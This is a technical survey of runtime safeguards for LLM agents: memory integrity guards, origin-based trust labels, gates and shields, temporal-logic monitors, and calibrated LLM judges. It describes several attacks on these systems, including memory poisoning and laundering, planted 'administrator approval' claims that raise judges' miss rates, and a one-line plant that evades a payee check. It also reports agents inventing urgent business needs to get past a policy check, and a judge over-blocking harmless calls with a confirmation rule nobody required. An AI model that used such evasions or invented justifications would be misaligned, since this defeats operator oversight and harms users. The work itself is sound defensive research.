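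They tested the three options with the values above. After the suspicious observation, the attacker waited before attempting the blocked action. The table shows how often the attempt succeeded:

| Iterations waited | Score starts afresh each time | Score fades | Score no longer falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

### LoopHarness's memory guard

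LoopHarness stores the agent's memory as a log to which the harness only adds entries. Each entry eⱼ gets a tag

hⱼ = HMACₖ(j ‖ eⱼ ‖ hⱼ₋₁)

where k is a secret key that the agent doesn't have and ‖ joins pieces of data. Each tag depends on the one before it. If someone changes the second entry, its stored tag no longer matches, and computing a new one requires the key. The same check detects inserted or reordered entries.

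Deleting the last few entries would leave a shorter chain that is still valid, so the harness saves authenticated checkpoints that record the log's length, the risk score and other counters. An attacker can still delete entries written since the last checkpoint, but the harness saves a new checkpoint every iteration.

The guard also controls each entry's trust level. The harness can lower this level automatically, but raising it requires a signed authorization. If the signature is missing, the guard flags the attempt and stores the entry at the lower level.

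At the start of each session and before every iteration, the harness recomputes the tags and checks for unsigned increases in trust. This detects changes written directly to disk without passing through the gate. If the harness finds tampering, it can roll back to the latest valid checkpoint. The rollback restores the entries but not the counters, so an attacker can't regain a used-up budget by damaging the memory.

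Finally, the harness feeds only a limited number of recent, trusted entries back into the context. Otherwise, the model would still read entries that the guard had marked as untrusted.

The guard protects an entry's text and trust level, but it doesn't check whether the text is true. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that a tamper-evident log can show that an entry changed but not that its content is harmful.

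### What the evaluation showed

Wu and colleagues took 200 harmless tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark with simulated tools, and arranged them in loops of ten. They added five kinds of attack, each in 200 loops. The agent's final action was always an ordinary benchmark task, but the circumstances made it illegitimate. For example, the task might rely on a stored policy that someone had altered after a crash. Every attacked loop had a harmless counterpart with the same task, and the two differed only in the record that made the action illegitimate.

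| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Safeguards with per-trajectory reset | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a fading risk score | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a judge that reads only the agent's final answer | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| The same, with an audit after the loop | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| LoopHarness | 0.1% | 96.9% |

The 0.1% is one attack out of 1,000. When the researchers removed the memory guard, 96.0% of the attacks on stored memory succeeded, so the guard was what had stopped them.

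The comparison with the other defenses is less informative because Wu and colleagues aimed each kind of attack at one component of LoopHarness. The alternatives mostly lacked the records needed to recognise the attacks, so their failure isn't surprising. The results also come from one run with one choice of models, on tasks that overlapped with those used to tune the system.

LoopHarness never lowers the risk score, which is a serious drawback when an attacker raises it on purpose. In another test, where the attacker tried only to trigger the permanent score, no loop completed all its tasks under LoopHarness, while every loop did under the ordinary safeguards. Wu and colleagues conclude that an operator needs an authenticated way to clear the score, which LoopHarness doesn't yet have.

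### The bound on unauthorised actions

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, such as payments or sent emails:

E[U] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ

B is a budget for suspicious actions, m is the largest number of irreversible actions in one iteration, and δ is a minimum detection rate. The length of the loop doesn't appear in the formula. The proof assumes that:

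- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and the harness tests the budget after every task.
- If an iteration contains an unauthorised action that the harness's rules accept, a separate checker detects it with probability at least δ, whatever happened before, and the loop then halts.
- The count of suspicious actions never goes down during the loop, even after a restart.

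The first part of the bound, B + m − 1, limits the number of actions that break the harness's written rules. The loop halts when a test finds that the count of these actions has reached B. At the previous test, the count is at most B − 1, and at most m more actions can follow before the loop halts. This part of the bound holds even if the checker is a language model that helps the attacker.

The other part covers actions that the written rules allow but the operator would not. If the checker has probability δ of detecting each iteration that contains such actions, the loop runs at most 1/δ of these iterations on average, each with up to m actions.

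With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 4 + 4 = 8 actions. If δ is 0.01, the bound rises to 204. Nobody has measured δ. In a test with 18 variants of an adaptive attack, no attack succeeded in the end, and LoopHarness responded to at least 50.8% of the attempts in every variant. Wu and colleagues caution that this rate isn't an estimate of δ.

LoopHarness's algorithm classifies a task's irreversible actions after the agent has carried them out, so the bound allows up to B + m − 1 rule-breaking actions to take effect. A gate that applied the same written rules beforehand would block them all. The count restarts at zero for every new loop, so the bound applies to each goal separately, not to the agent's whole lifetime.

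### Binding authority to origin

The memory guard does not determine how much trust an entry should start with. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) bases that trust on the channel through which the text arrived. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify a consequential action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes can only inform its answers, and text from untrusted sources has no authority.

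These labels have to stay accurate despite what Louck calls laundering, in which untrusted text comes to look trustworthy. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, or several planted entries may appear to confirm one another. In Louck's design, everything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, including the output of a tool that received such text.

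An untrusted entry can still lead to an action if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and a bank, confirm the relevant value. Otherwise the user has to approve the action with a single-use authorization that names the tool, the value and the amount. When Louck removed confirmation by other sources, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

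A model checker examined a small version of this design with three memory entries and up to two sessions. Untrusted memory did not cause a consequential action without confirmation or approval in any of the 3,270 reachable states. The argument that this also holds for larger memories was made partly by hand. For instance, rewriting a note changes only text that the gate never reads, so it can't change the gate's decision.

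In tests with eight language models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time, both without a defense and with one that scored the text's trustworthiness. They succeeded 47% of the time when the defense tracked how entries derived from one another, and never with Louck's design. Louck built versions of the other types of defense for these tests rather than using the original products.

The result depends on correct origin labels and on tracing each tool argument back to the memory it came from. Tracing is difficult because the model can combine or rephrase the fragments it reads from memory. The design also doesn't stop untrusted memory from biasing the agent's answers.

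### Keeping untrusted memory out of the context

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the tracing problem by keeping untrusted memory from its main model until someone approves it. Until then, the main model receives only an opaque handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content. A separate model without access to tools searches the untrusted memory.

For example, a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to their sister. An earlier web search left both the number and a planted instruction in memory. The agent requests the dentist's contact details and receives a handle that stands for the stored text and would look the same if the search had found nothing. It then calls the email tool with the sister's address, which the user typed, and the handle as the message. Before the email is sent, a gate shows the user the exact text behind the handle. The user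 approves the email if the text is the phone number and rejects it if the text is the planted instruction, in which case the agent sends nothing.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this interface:

- **Action integrity:** Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user accepted for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity:** If two runs have the same user input and random choices, and the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both, even if the hidden memory differs.

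Checking reasoning integrity requires comparing two runs, so PerMIT can't enforce it by judging each run on its own. Instead, it restricts what the model receives. Lean verified the core of both proofs for a single user, but this verification doesn't cover whether any real harness implements the interface correctly.

Action integrity also assumes that each acceptance reflects the user's intent, but a tired user or a language model acting as judge can accept a harmful value. An accepted value also stays approved for that tool in later tasks, whereas Louck's authorizations expire after one use. Two harmless values that a user accepted separately could therefore become harmful when the agent combines them.

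On a benchmark of delayed memory attacks, none succeeded when a language model judge decided what the gate accepted. But even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10% succeeded with any of the four agent models, so this result is weaker evidence for the judges than it seems. The judges also made the agent less useful. On a scale of 0 to 100, usefulness was between 86 and 96 with perfect decisions, between 79 and 90 when the agent's own model decided, and as low as 50 with one small judge.

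| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopHarness's memory guard | The harness detects altered entries and unsigned increases in trust | The attacker can't obtain the key | False text that enters with a trusted label |
| Louck's origin labels | Untrusted memory can't cause a consequential action without confirmation or approval | Origins are correct, and the monitor can trace values | Biased answers |
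| PerMIT | Untrusted memory reaches a sensitive tool only as an exact value that someone accepted | The harness implements the interface, and acceptances are sound | Harmful combinations and later reuse of accepted values |

Simpler memory checks may have only small drawbacks in ordinary use. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four of them on harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy and at most a 4.5% increase in tokens. But one check, in which a language model judged each retrieved memory, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a review found that 48 of 50 sampled removals had no justification in the text. The test provides little evidence about how checking origins would affect accuracy or token use, because every message counted as coming from the user.

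A memory entry from a trusted source may no longer be valid. Suppose a user lets the assistant pay a supplier, then withdraws the permission three months later. The original entry is still authentic and unaltered, but the permission it records has ended. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) therefore distinguishes checking a record's origin from checking its validity when the agent retrieves it. A gate can check validity by looking up the permission in the monitor's own record before each payment, as long as resets don't erase the withdrawal.

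## How do agents perform when calls are refused, corrected or answered with advice?

A gate that blocks a payment guarantees only that this payment does not go through. The agent still has to finish its task, and whether it succeeds depends partly on whether it receives a bare refusal, a reason, or a suggestion of what to do next.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets whoever writes a rule choose how the system responds when the rule is triggered. Each rule names an event, some conditions and a response. For example, before any bank transfer to someone outside the user's family, the system asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or report the violation to the model and let it plan a correction. In a test with a robot agent, handwritten rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop, but the share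 of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

One would expect extra rules to cause a small loss like this, but newer studies show that blocking calls can also make agents complete more tasks.

### When blocking raises task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the written policy forbids. If the agent cancels a booking that isn't eligible, it gets no error message, and the database is wrong at the end. Such silent errors made up 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures.

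The four gates read the database before the agent changes anything. They check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the policy, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before writing to it. If a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

| Agent | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
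|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All 50, five runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | All 50, fifteen new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | The 26 where a gate blocked a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | The other 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | All 50, five runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | The 18 where a gate blocked a call | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | The other 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

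The first two rows show the same experiment with five and fifteen runs, and their results are similar. Most of the gain comes from tasks where a gate intervened, and the small changes on other tasks could be due to chance. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

Blocking helps here because the forbidden change would have ruined the task anyway, and with the database intact, the agent can still find a permitted solution. The gates also don't depend on what the customer claims. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 runs, while agents without them solved it at most once in 16.

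A gate doesn't help if the agent never finds a permitted alternative. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five times. A gate also doesn't help much if the tools already enforce the policy. The retail tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden requests, and on eight retail tasks the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The drop could be chance, but a bug in one gate also blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

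A badly written gate can block the right action. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which appear in the benchmark's reference solutions. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which appear in those solutions.

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but their removal test supports this only weakly. Success fell by 2 points when they removed that gate from a set of five, and rose by 3 to 6 points when they removed any one of the others. If the cancellation gate produced most of the 12-point gain, removing it would probably cause a larger drop.

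The gates were also written for the same tasks they were tested on. The agent received a reason with the block, and the tests didn't separate the effects of the two, so part of the gain may come from the reason.

### Why blocked agents repeat the same call

A bare refusal rules out one call without identifying a permitted one. The model's next prompt is then almost the same as the last, so the model probably tends to repeat the call. Anand and colleagues found that this repetition was the most common failure of the other monitors they tested.

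One of these was DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against a written policy. In one run, Gemma 4, a small open model, was trying to book a flight, and DynaGuard blocked 50 of its calls in a row, including plain flight searches. The reason was always that the agent first had to get the user's confirmation, which the manual didn't require for this task. DynaGuard received only the calls that had been carried out, so it had no record of those it had blocked.

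AgentSpec's rules led to similar failures. In another task, the user asked for business class on a 90-minute flight, which the manual allows only for an urgent business need. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight.

Explaining a refusal to an agent can even make things worse. Without a monitor, the booking tool rejected business class bookings with a message that they required an urgent need, and agents then often invented one. DynaGuard blocked these invented needs in 10 runs and let them through in 2.

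### How MENTOR finds the next permitted call

MENTOR, the system of Anand and colleagues, returns a specific call that the agent may make next. To find one, it needs rules about both the order of calls and their arguments. It derives them once from a company's written manual and reuses them for every task:

1. A language model translates the manual into LTL formulas and constraints on arguments.
2. Another model writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares these labels with the verdicts of the formal rules, and the models revise the rules or the labels where they disagree. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right, but not a proof.
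3. An algorithm turns the LTL formulas into a game like the one behind a classical shield.
4. In each position, the algorithm marks calls as unsafe if they break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable. It marks calls as progressing if they bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty.

The agent may still make safe calls that don't bring it closer to its goal, but their results include a reminder of what is left to do.

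In the business-trip example from earlier, the user wants to travel from Toronto to Chicago in business class and gives no urgent reason. For a route from x to y, the rules about checking the distance first and not flying less than 500 km are

¬(book_train(x, y) ∨ book_flight(x, y)) W check_distance(x, y)

G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬book_flight(x, y))

Each route has its own record, so checking Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

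The duty to book the trip becomes

F(train_confirmed(x, y) ∨ flight_confirmed(x, y))

Finally, a constraint on the arguments of a flight booking covers the travel class:

class = business → business_allowed

Here business_allowed is true only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A run might go like this:

| Step | The agent's call | MENTOR's decision | What the agent receives |
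|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Block | The rule, and the suggestion to check the distance |
| 2 | Book a flight | Block | The same |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allow | The distance, 700 km, and a reminder that the booking is still open |
| 4 | Book a flight in business class | Block | The rule, and the same call with economy class |
| 5 | Book a flight in economy class | Allow | The confirmation |

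The game alone would have allowed the fourth call, because booking a flight is the right next step once the agent has checked the distance. The separate check on arguments catches the travel class, and a constraint solver finds a permitted value to suggest. After the fifth call, the duty is fulfilled and the agent may end the session with *done*.

The request and some tool results are ordinary text, so another language model has to convert them into the values that the rules use. That model can make mistakes that the formal part doesn't detect.

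### How much MENTOR improves results

The main measure is Pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all five of five runs. This is a demanding standard. If an agent succeeded in 80% of runs and the runs were independent, it would reach only

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Anand and colleagues tested two small proprietary models on four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark that checks whether agents follow a manual. Sneaky Sasquatch is a domain whose tasks include treating patients. Each cell gives Pass^5 without a shield and then with MENTOR's advice as text:

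| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Every score rose, but the standard errors are mostly 6 to 8 points, so a gain as small as Haiku's in retail could be due to chance. Haiku's average success per run in retail rose more clearly, from 29% to 41%. The shield seems to have helped Haiku succeed more often on many tasks, but not reliably.

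The gains were largest when weak models had to follow simple but strict procedures. On the banking tasks in another benchmark, AgentOrca, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 76%, while the stronger Qwen3.6 27B went from 82% to 90%. With MENTOR, Gemma 4 reached 72% in the Operations domain, more than either proprietary model reached without it.

The comparison with other monitors is more mixed. This table gives the average success per run in the Operations domain, with standard errors of 5 to 7 points:

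| Agent | No monitor | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 34% | 27% | 20% | 61% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62% | 71% | 66% | 34% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 69% | 65% | 39% | 84% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 72% | 84% | 75% | 51% | 79% |

Progent checks each call against constraints that a language model can rewrite during the run. In the tests, its rules checked an argument's type but not its exact value, so it also let the business-class requests through.

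The three smaller models did best with MENTOR, but Qwen3.6 did slightly better with AgentSpec. A stronger model may often find the permitted call without being told what it is. The comparison is reasonably fair, because Anand and colleagues used MENTOR's translation process to write AgentSpec's rules. But they didn't test MENTOR with its advice switched off, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the advice and how much from more accurate blocking.

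The main results for MENTOR leave out a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, because its scoring ignores the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, an agent has to look up a patient's details and then use them to register the patient. Without a shield, 68% of the Qwen3 runs that the benchmark counted as successful contained a registration that didn't match what the agent had looked up. With MENTOR's text advice, none did.

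### Correcting a call while the model writes it

Advice only works if the agent follows it. In one Sneaky Sasquatch task, Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium. It tried to give the patient milk without checking the inventory. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested checking first. Llama made other calls instead, tried the milk again and never treated the patient.

MENTOR can also act earlier, if the operator has access to the probabilities with which the model chooses its next token, the small piece of text it writes at each step. It changes the probability p of a token to

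- 0, if the token can lead only to unsafe calls
- p + η·b, if the token is part of a progressing call
- p, otherwise

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the tests, η was 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent makes a different call.

Suppose the agent hasn't checked the distance yet, and its next token is "book" with probability 0.6, "check" with 0.3 and something else with 0.1. Both booking calls are unsafe, so "book" drops to 0. "Check" rises to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is 0.8/0.9 ≈ 89% after rescaling. If the agent does something else and then faces the same choice, b is 2 and the probability of "check" becomes 1.3/1.4 ≈ 93%.

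With changed probabilities, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient. Its Pass^5 across the four MANTRA domains rose from roughly 5–20% without a shield to 30–60%. Stronger models often did better with text. In Sneaky Sasquatch, with the same model labelling the tool results, Llama scored 9% with text and 42% with changed probabilities, while Gemma 4 scored 79% and 65%. MENTOR still checks the finished call because two arguments that are each permitted can be forbidden together.

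Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, also intervenes before a call is complete. Its rules cover the sequence of calls and the data they use. For example, the agent must identify the customer before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer. When the model has written a call, a solver checks whether the run could still satisfy all the rules. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With open models it can go back to the start of the call, but with closed models it must resend the whole prompt.

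The tests used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule:

| Agent | Tasks | No monitor | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 9.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | Airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 17.0% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 76.5% | – | – | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 42.0% | – | – | 43.5% |
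| GPT-5 | Retail | 71.0% | – | – | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 38.0% | – | – | 42.8% |

No agent broke a rule under Agent-C, as its design ensures. This compliance explains part of the gain in success. Without a monitor, Qwen3 32B followed the rules in only 37.7% of the retail tasks, so its success rate couldn't have been higher than that. The two proprietary models gained little, but on 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

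Going back to the start of a call worked better than resending the whole prompt. With Qwen3 8B, the success rate on the retail tasks was 42.1% when going back and 36.5% when resending, which also used about two-thirds more output tokens.

### Warning the agent or ending the run

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared a mild response to violations with a harsh one under the same rules. The tasks are artificial procedures, such as fetching a list of numbers, passing the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, then combining the results. In the mild version, the monitor blocks a forbidden call and returns a warning, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. In the harsh version, the monitor ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

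The score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, averaged over 360 runs for each model and setting:

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | End after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
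| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Average | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.747 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models. Ending the run gave a slightly lower average score than no enforcement. The paper's text calls termination the worst setting for four models, but its table shows this for only three. The score also penalizes missed required steps, so ending a run early can lower it even when doing so prevents further violations. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well termination prevents harm.

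Elkoussy and Perez report that their agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, unlike those of Anand and colleagues. Most of the models Elkoussy and Perez used were much larger, and the warnings came from explicit rules instead of a judge that was sometimes wrong. They also let a repeated call through, so an agent couldn't get stuck on it for 50 steps.

### How often a rule would interfere with harmless work

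A monitor that often blocks harmless calls gives the agent many chances to get stuck. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often general rules would fire on recorded runs. They wrote five rules in a temporal logic that can also refer to data and time limits. The rules required earlier approval for risky actions, which were deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out and controlling devices.

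In AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, the rules fired in 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. They flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks whose steps mostly look harmless on their own. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, they fired in 97.4% of successful attacks but also in 79.2% of harmless runs, because paying bills is an ordinary part of banking.

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so rules that required an earlier approval flagged every risky action, just as a keyword list would have. Rules that used more of the history, such as where a payee's details came from, separated attacks from harmless runs better. But an attacker could evade a simple version of the payee check by planting one line, which worked in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by accepting only details that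 came from the proper lookup.

They replayed old runs, so their figures measure how often a monitor would have intervened but not how the agents would have reacted. An agent asked for approval, for example, might have obtained it and finished the task.

### The missing test of a full reset

None of the studies cited here compares a full reset with blocking and shielding on the same tasks. The harsh setting of Elkoussy and Perez comes closest, but it ends the run, whereas a reset would restart the agent with an empty context.

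A reset could help a stuck agent by removing its failed attempts and any invented excuses from the context. But the agent would start again from the same request and might make the same forbidden call. It could also repeat work that the reset didn't undo, such as booking a second flight because it no longer has a record of the first.

A fair test must give every method the same total number of calls, because extra attempts alone can raise success. In Sneaky Sasquatch, GPT-5.4 mini without a shield succeeded in 71% of single runs, but on 95% of the tasks it succeeded at least once in five runs. The test must also count duplicate bookings and payments, which a score based only on rule violations could miss.

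## What can be guaranteed when a rule depends on the meaning of text?

VRASED's monitor recognises an access to the key by comparing an address with the limits of a range. If the signal is accurate, the answer is always right. Many rules for AI agents have no such test. Ray's example is an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list:

G(send ∧ ¬approved → ¬personal)

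The harness can look up whether the recipient is approved. Whether the message contains personal data depends on what the text means, so a judge, usually another language model, has to decide.

If "flagged" means that the judge found personal data, a gate can perfectly enforce

G(send ∧ ¬approved → ¬flagged)

A model checker could verify this gate the way it verified VRASED's circuit, but the proof wouldn't cover personal data that the judge missed. Ray's enforceability theorem has the same limit, because it assumes that every such question gets a correct answer.

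Rules about spending caps or revoked access don't need an LLM judge, and their guarantee stays exact as long as the judge can't overrule them. For agents that improve themselves, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a mechanical rejection always override a model's approval.

### The judge's error curve

A judge can miss a violation or cause a false block of a harmless call. Suppose that it rates emails as low, medium or high risk, with these frequencies:

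| Rating | Emails with personal data | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 70% |
| Medium | 15% | 25% |
| High | 80% | 5% |

A gate that blocks only the high rating misses 20% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless emails. If it also blocks the medium rating, it misses 5% and blocks 30%. A company that tolerates 10% misses does best with a gate that blocks every high rating and a random two-thirds of the medium ones. The false blocks then come to

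5% + ⅔ · 25% ≈ 21.7%

No other way of using these ratings does better. For each percentage point of false blocks, blocking on a high rating prevents 16 points of misses, a medium rating 0.6 and a low rating 0.07, so the gate should block all high ratings before any medium ones, and all medium ratings before any low ones. This order is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, and the best achievable combinations of misses and false blocks form the judge's error curve. Ray applies the lemma to a single decision whose inputs don't depend on the gate. In that case, the error curve is exactly the trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, and no wrapper that uses the same information can beat it.

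A better judge can still make fewer errors on the same email, because this judge's three-level rating discards most of the text. But for any given rate of false blocks, the text sets a minimum rate of missed violations, which no judge can improve on without further information. A second judge's score adds information to the first score if the first doesn't determine it. If two judges each miss 10% of violations and block 5% of harmless calls, a gate that blocks a call when either judge flags it misses between 0% and 10% of violations and blocks between 5% and 10% of harmless calls, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap.

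Whether a call is authorised can depend on context outside the call itself. Ray presented 123 calls from AgentDojo in two versions with identical wording. In one, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which has no authority. A judge that reads only the call can't tell the versions apart and scores 50%. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56.1%.

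### Calibrating the gate on known violations

The operator doesn't know the judge's error curve, but can choose a threshold that limits misses without knowing it. The method is called conformal risk control. The operator collects n calls that are known to break the rule and sorts them by the judge's risk score. For runs of up to H calls and a tolerated failure probability of δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

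k = ⌊(n + 1) · δ/H⌋

The gate blocks every call that scores at or above the threshold. If k is 0, it blocks every call.

With 99 known violations, a single decision (H = 1) and δ = 10%, k is 10. Ties aside, a new violation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets past the gate only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, so the probability is 10%. That probability is an average over possible calibration samples, and a gate calibrated on an unlucky sample can let through more than 10% of new violations.

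For runs of 20 calls with the same δ, k is ⌊100 · 0.005⌋ = 0, so the gate blocks everything. This satisfies the certificate because no violation gets through, but the agent can't do any work. The operator would need at least 199 known violations to get any other threshold. Calibrating on whole runs instead of single calls removes the division by H but requires the calibration runs to be statistically similar to the later ones.

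The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration violations together with the new ones wouldn't change their joint probability distribution. A new kind of violation or a different agent can break this assumption. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested calibrated thresholds for structured outputs on data from other sources, and the thresholds missed their target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that withheld an output whenever it couldn't certify the risk never missed its target. But it also needed the correct answers for the withheld outputs, so if it gated an agent's calls, someone would have to review the blocked ones.

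An attacker can break the assumption on purpose. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had given approval to 35 violating instructions and left the threshold at 0.5. For 8 of 11 judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's miss rate, for example, went from 22.9% to 80%. The results for the other three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were inconclusive.

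If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η per call, the bound on the failure probability becomes δ + H·η. The operator can restore the original bound by calibrating to the stricter target δ/H − η, if that is positive. But this requires a proven upper limit on how much any attack can raise the miss rate, and testing particular attacks gives only a lower limit.

### The test with 23 judges

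Ray had 23 models score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo: 97 user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The probability that a model scored a random attack above a random user task ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%. Larger models weren't consistently better. No model was significantly better than Gemma 2 9B, which reached 81.3%, though the sample was too small to show that they were equally good.

Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. At δ = 5%, all 23 gates blocked everything, because half of the attacks is only 17 or 18, which makes k = 0. At δ = 10%, the gate with Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless tasks. At δ = 20%, it missed 13.8% of attacks, but the statistical upper bound on its miss rate was 26.4%, so the test couldn't confirm that it met the target.

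The judges received only the instructions, without the tool calls or the history before them. Some of the attackers' goals look harmless unless the judge knows where they came from, so the test probably understates how well a judge with full context could do.

### What blocking changes

A block can change what the agent proposes next. Suppose two agents behave identically without a gate: 20% of their first proposals are violations, and their second proposals are always harmless. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so a gate that must catch every violation has to block the first proposal. After the block, agent A proposes only harmless actions, which the gate can allow. Agent B's next proposal is a violation half the time, so the gate has to block it too. On average, the gate blocks 0.8 harmless actions per run of agent A and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 per run of agent B. No analysis of runs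 without a gate can predict this difference, however many runs there are.

The gate may also need to keep track of its own blocks. In another of Ray's examples, a blocked agent tries again, and its second proposal gets the same score whatever the first one scored. The second proposal is a violation with probability 60% if the first score was high and 2% if it was low. At a 5% risk per run, the best gate that used the history blocked 0.55 harmless proposals on average, compared with 1.14 for gates with a fixed threshold.

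Ray therefore also reran AgentDojo with a gate in place. The agent was Qwen2.5 7B, and each setting had 949 runs with a prompt injection attack:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B as judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge clearly reduced attacks, but only by blocking most calls. On the workspace tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it lowered completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The improvement with the 7B judge could be due to chance.

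The static scores predicted these results poorly. On the instructions from the Slack tasks, the 3B judge ranked attacks above user tasks only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for Gemma 2 9B. But in the reruns, the 3B gate cut successful attacks on Slack from 25 to 3 of 105, while Gemma made no significant difference. This is partly because of the thresholds: the 3B gate blocked 60% of the Slack calls, while Gemma, at thresholds of 0.9 and above, blocked at most 3%.

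A second comparison paired 389 runs with and without a gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent. Some of them may be due to random variation, since the number of successful attacks without a gate changed from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated those runs.

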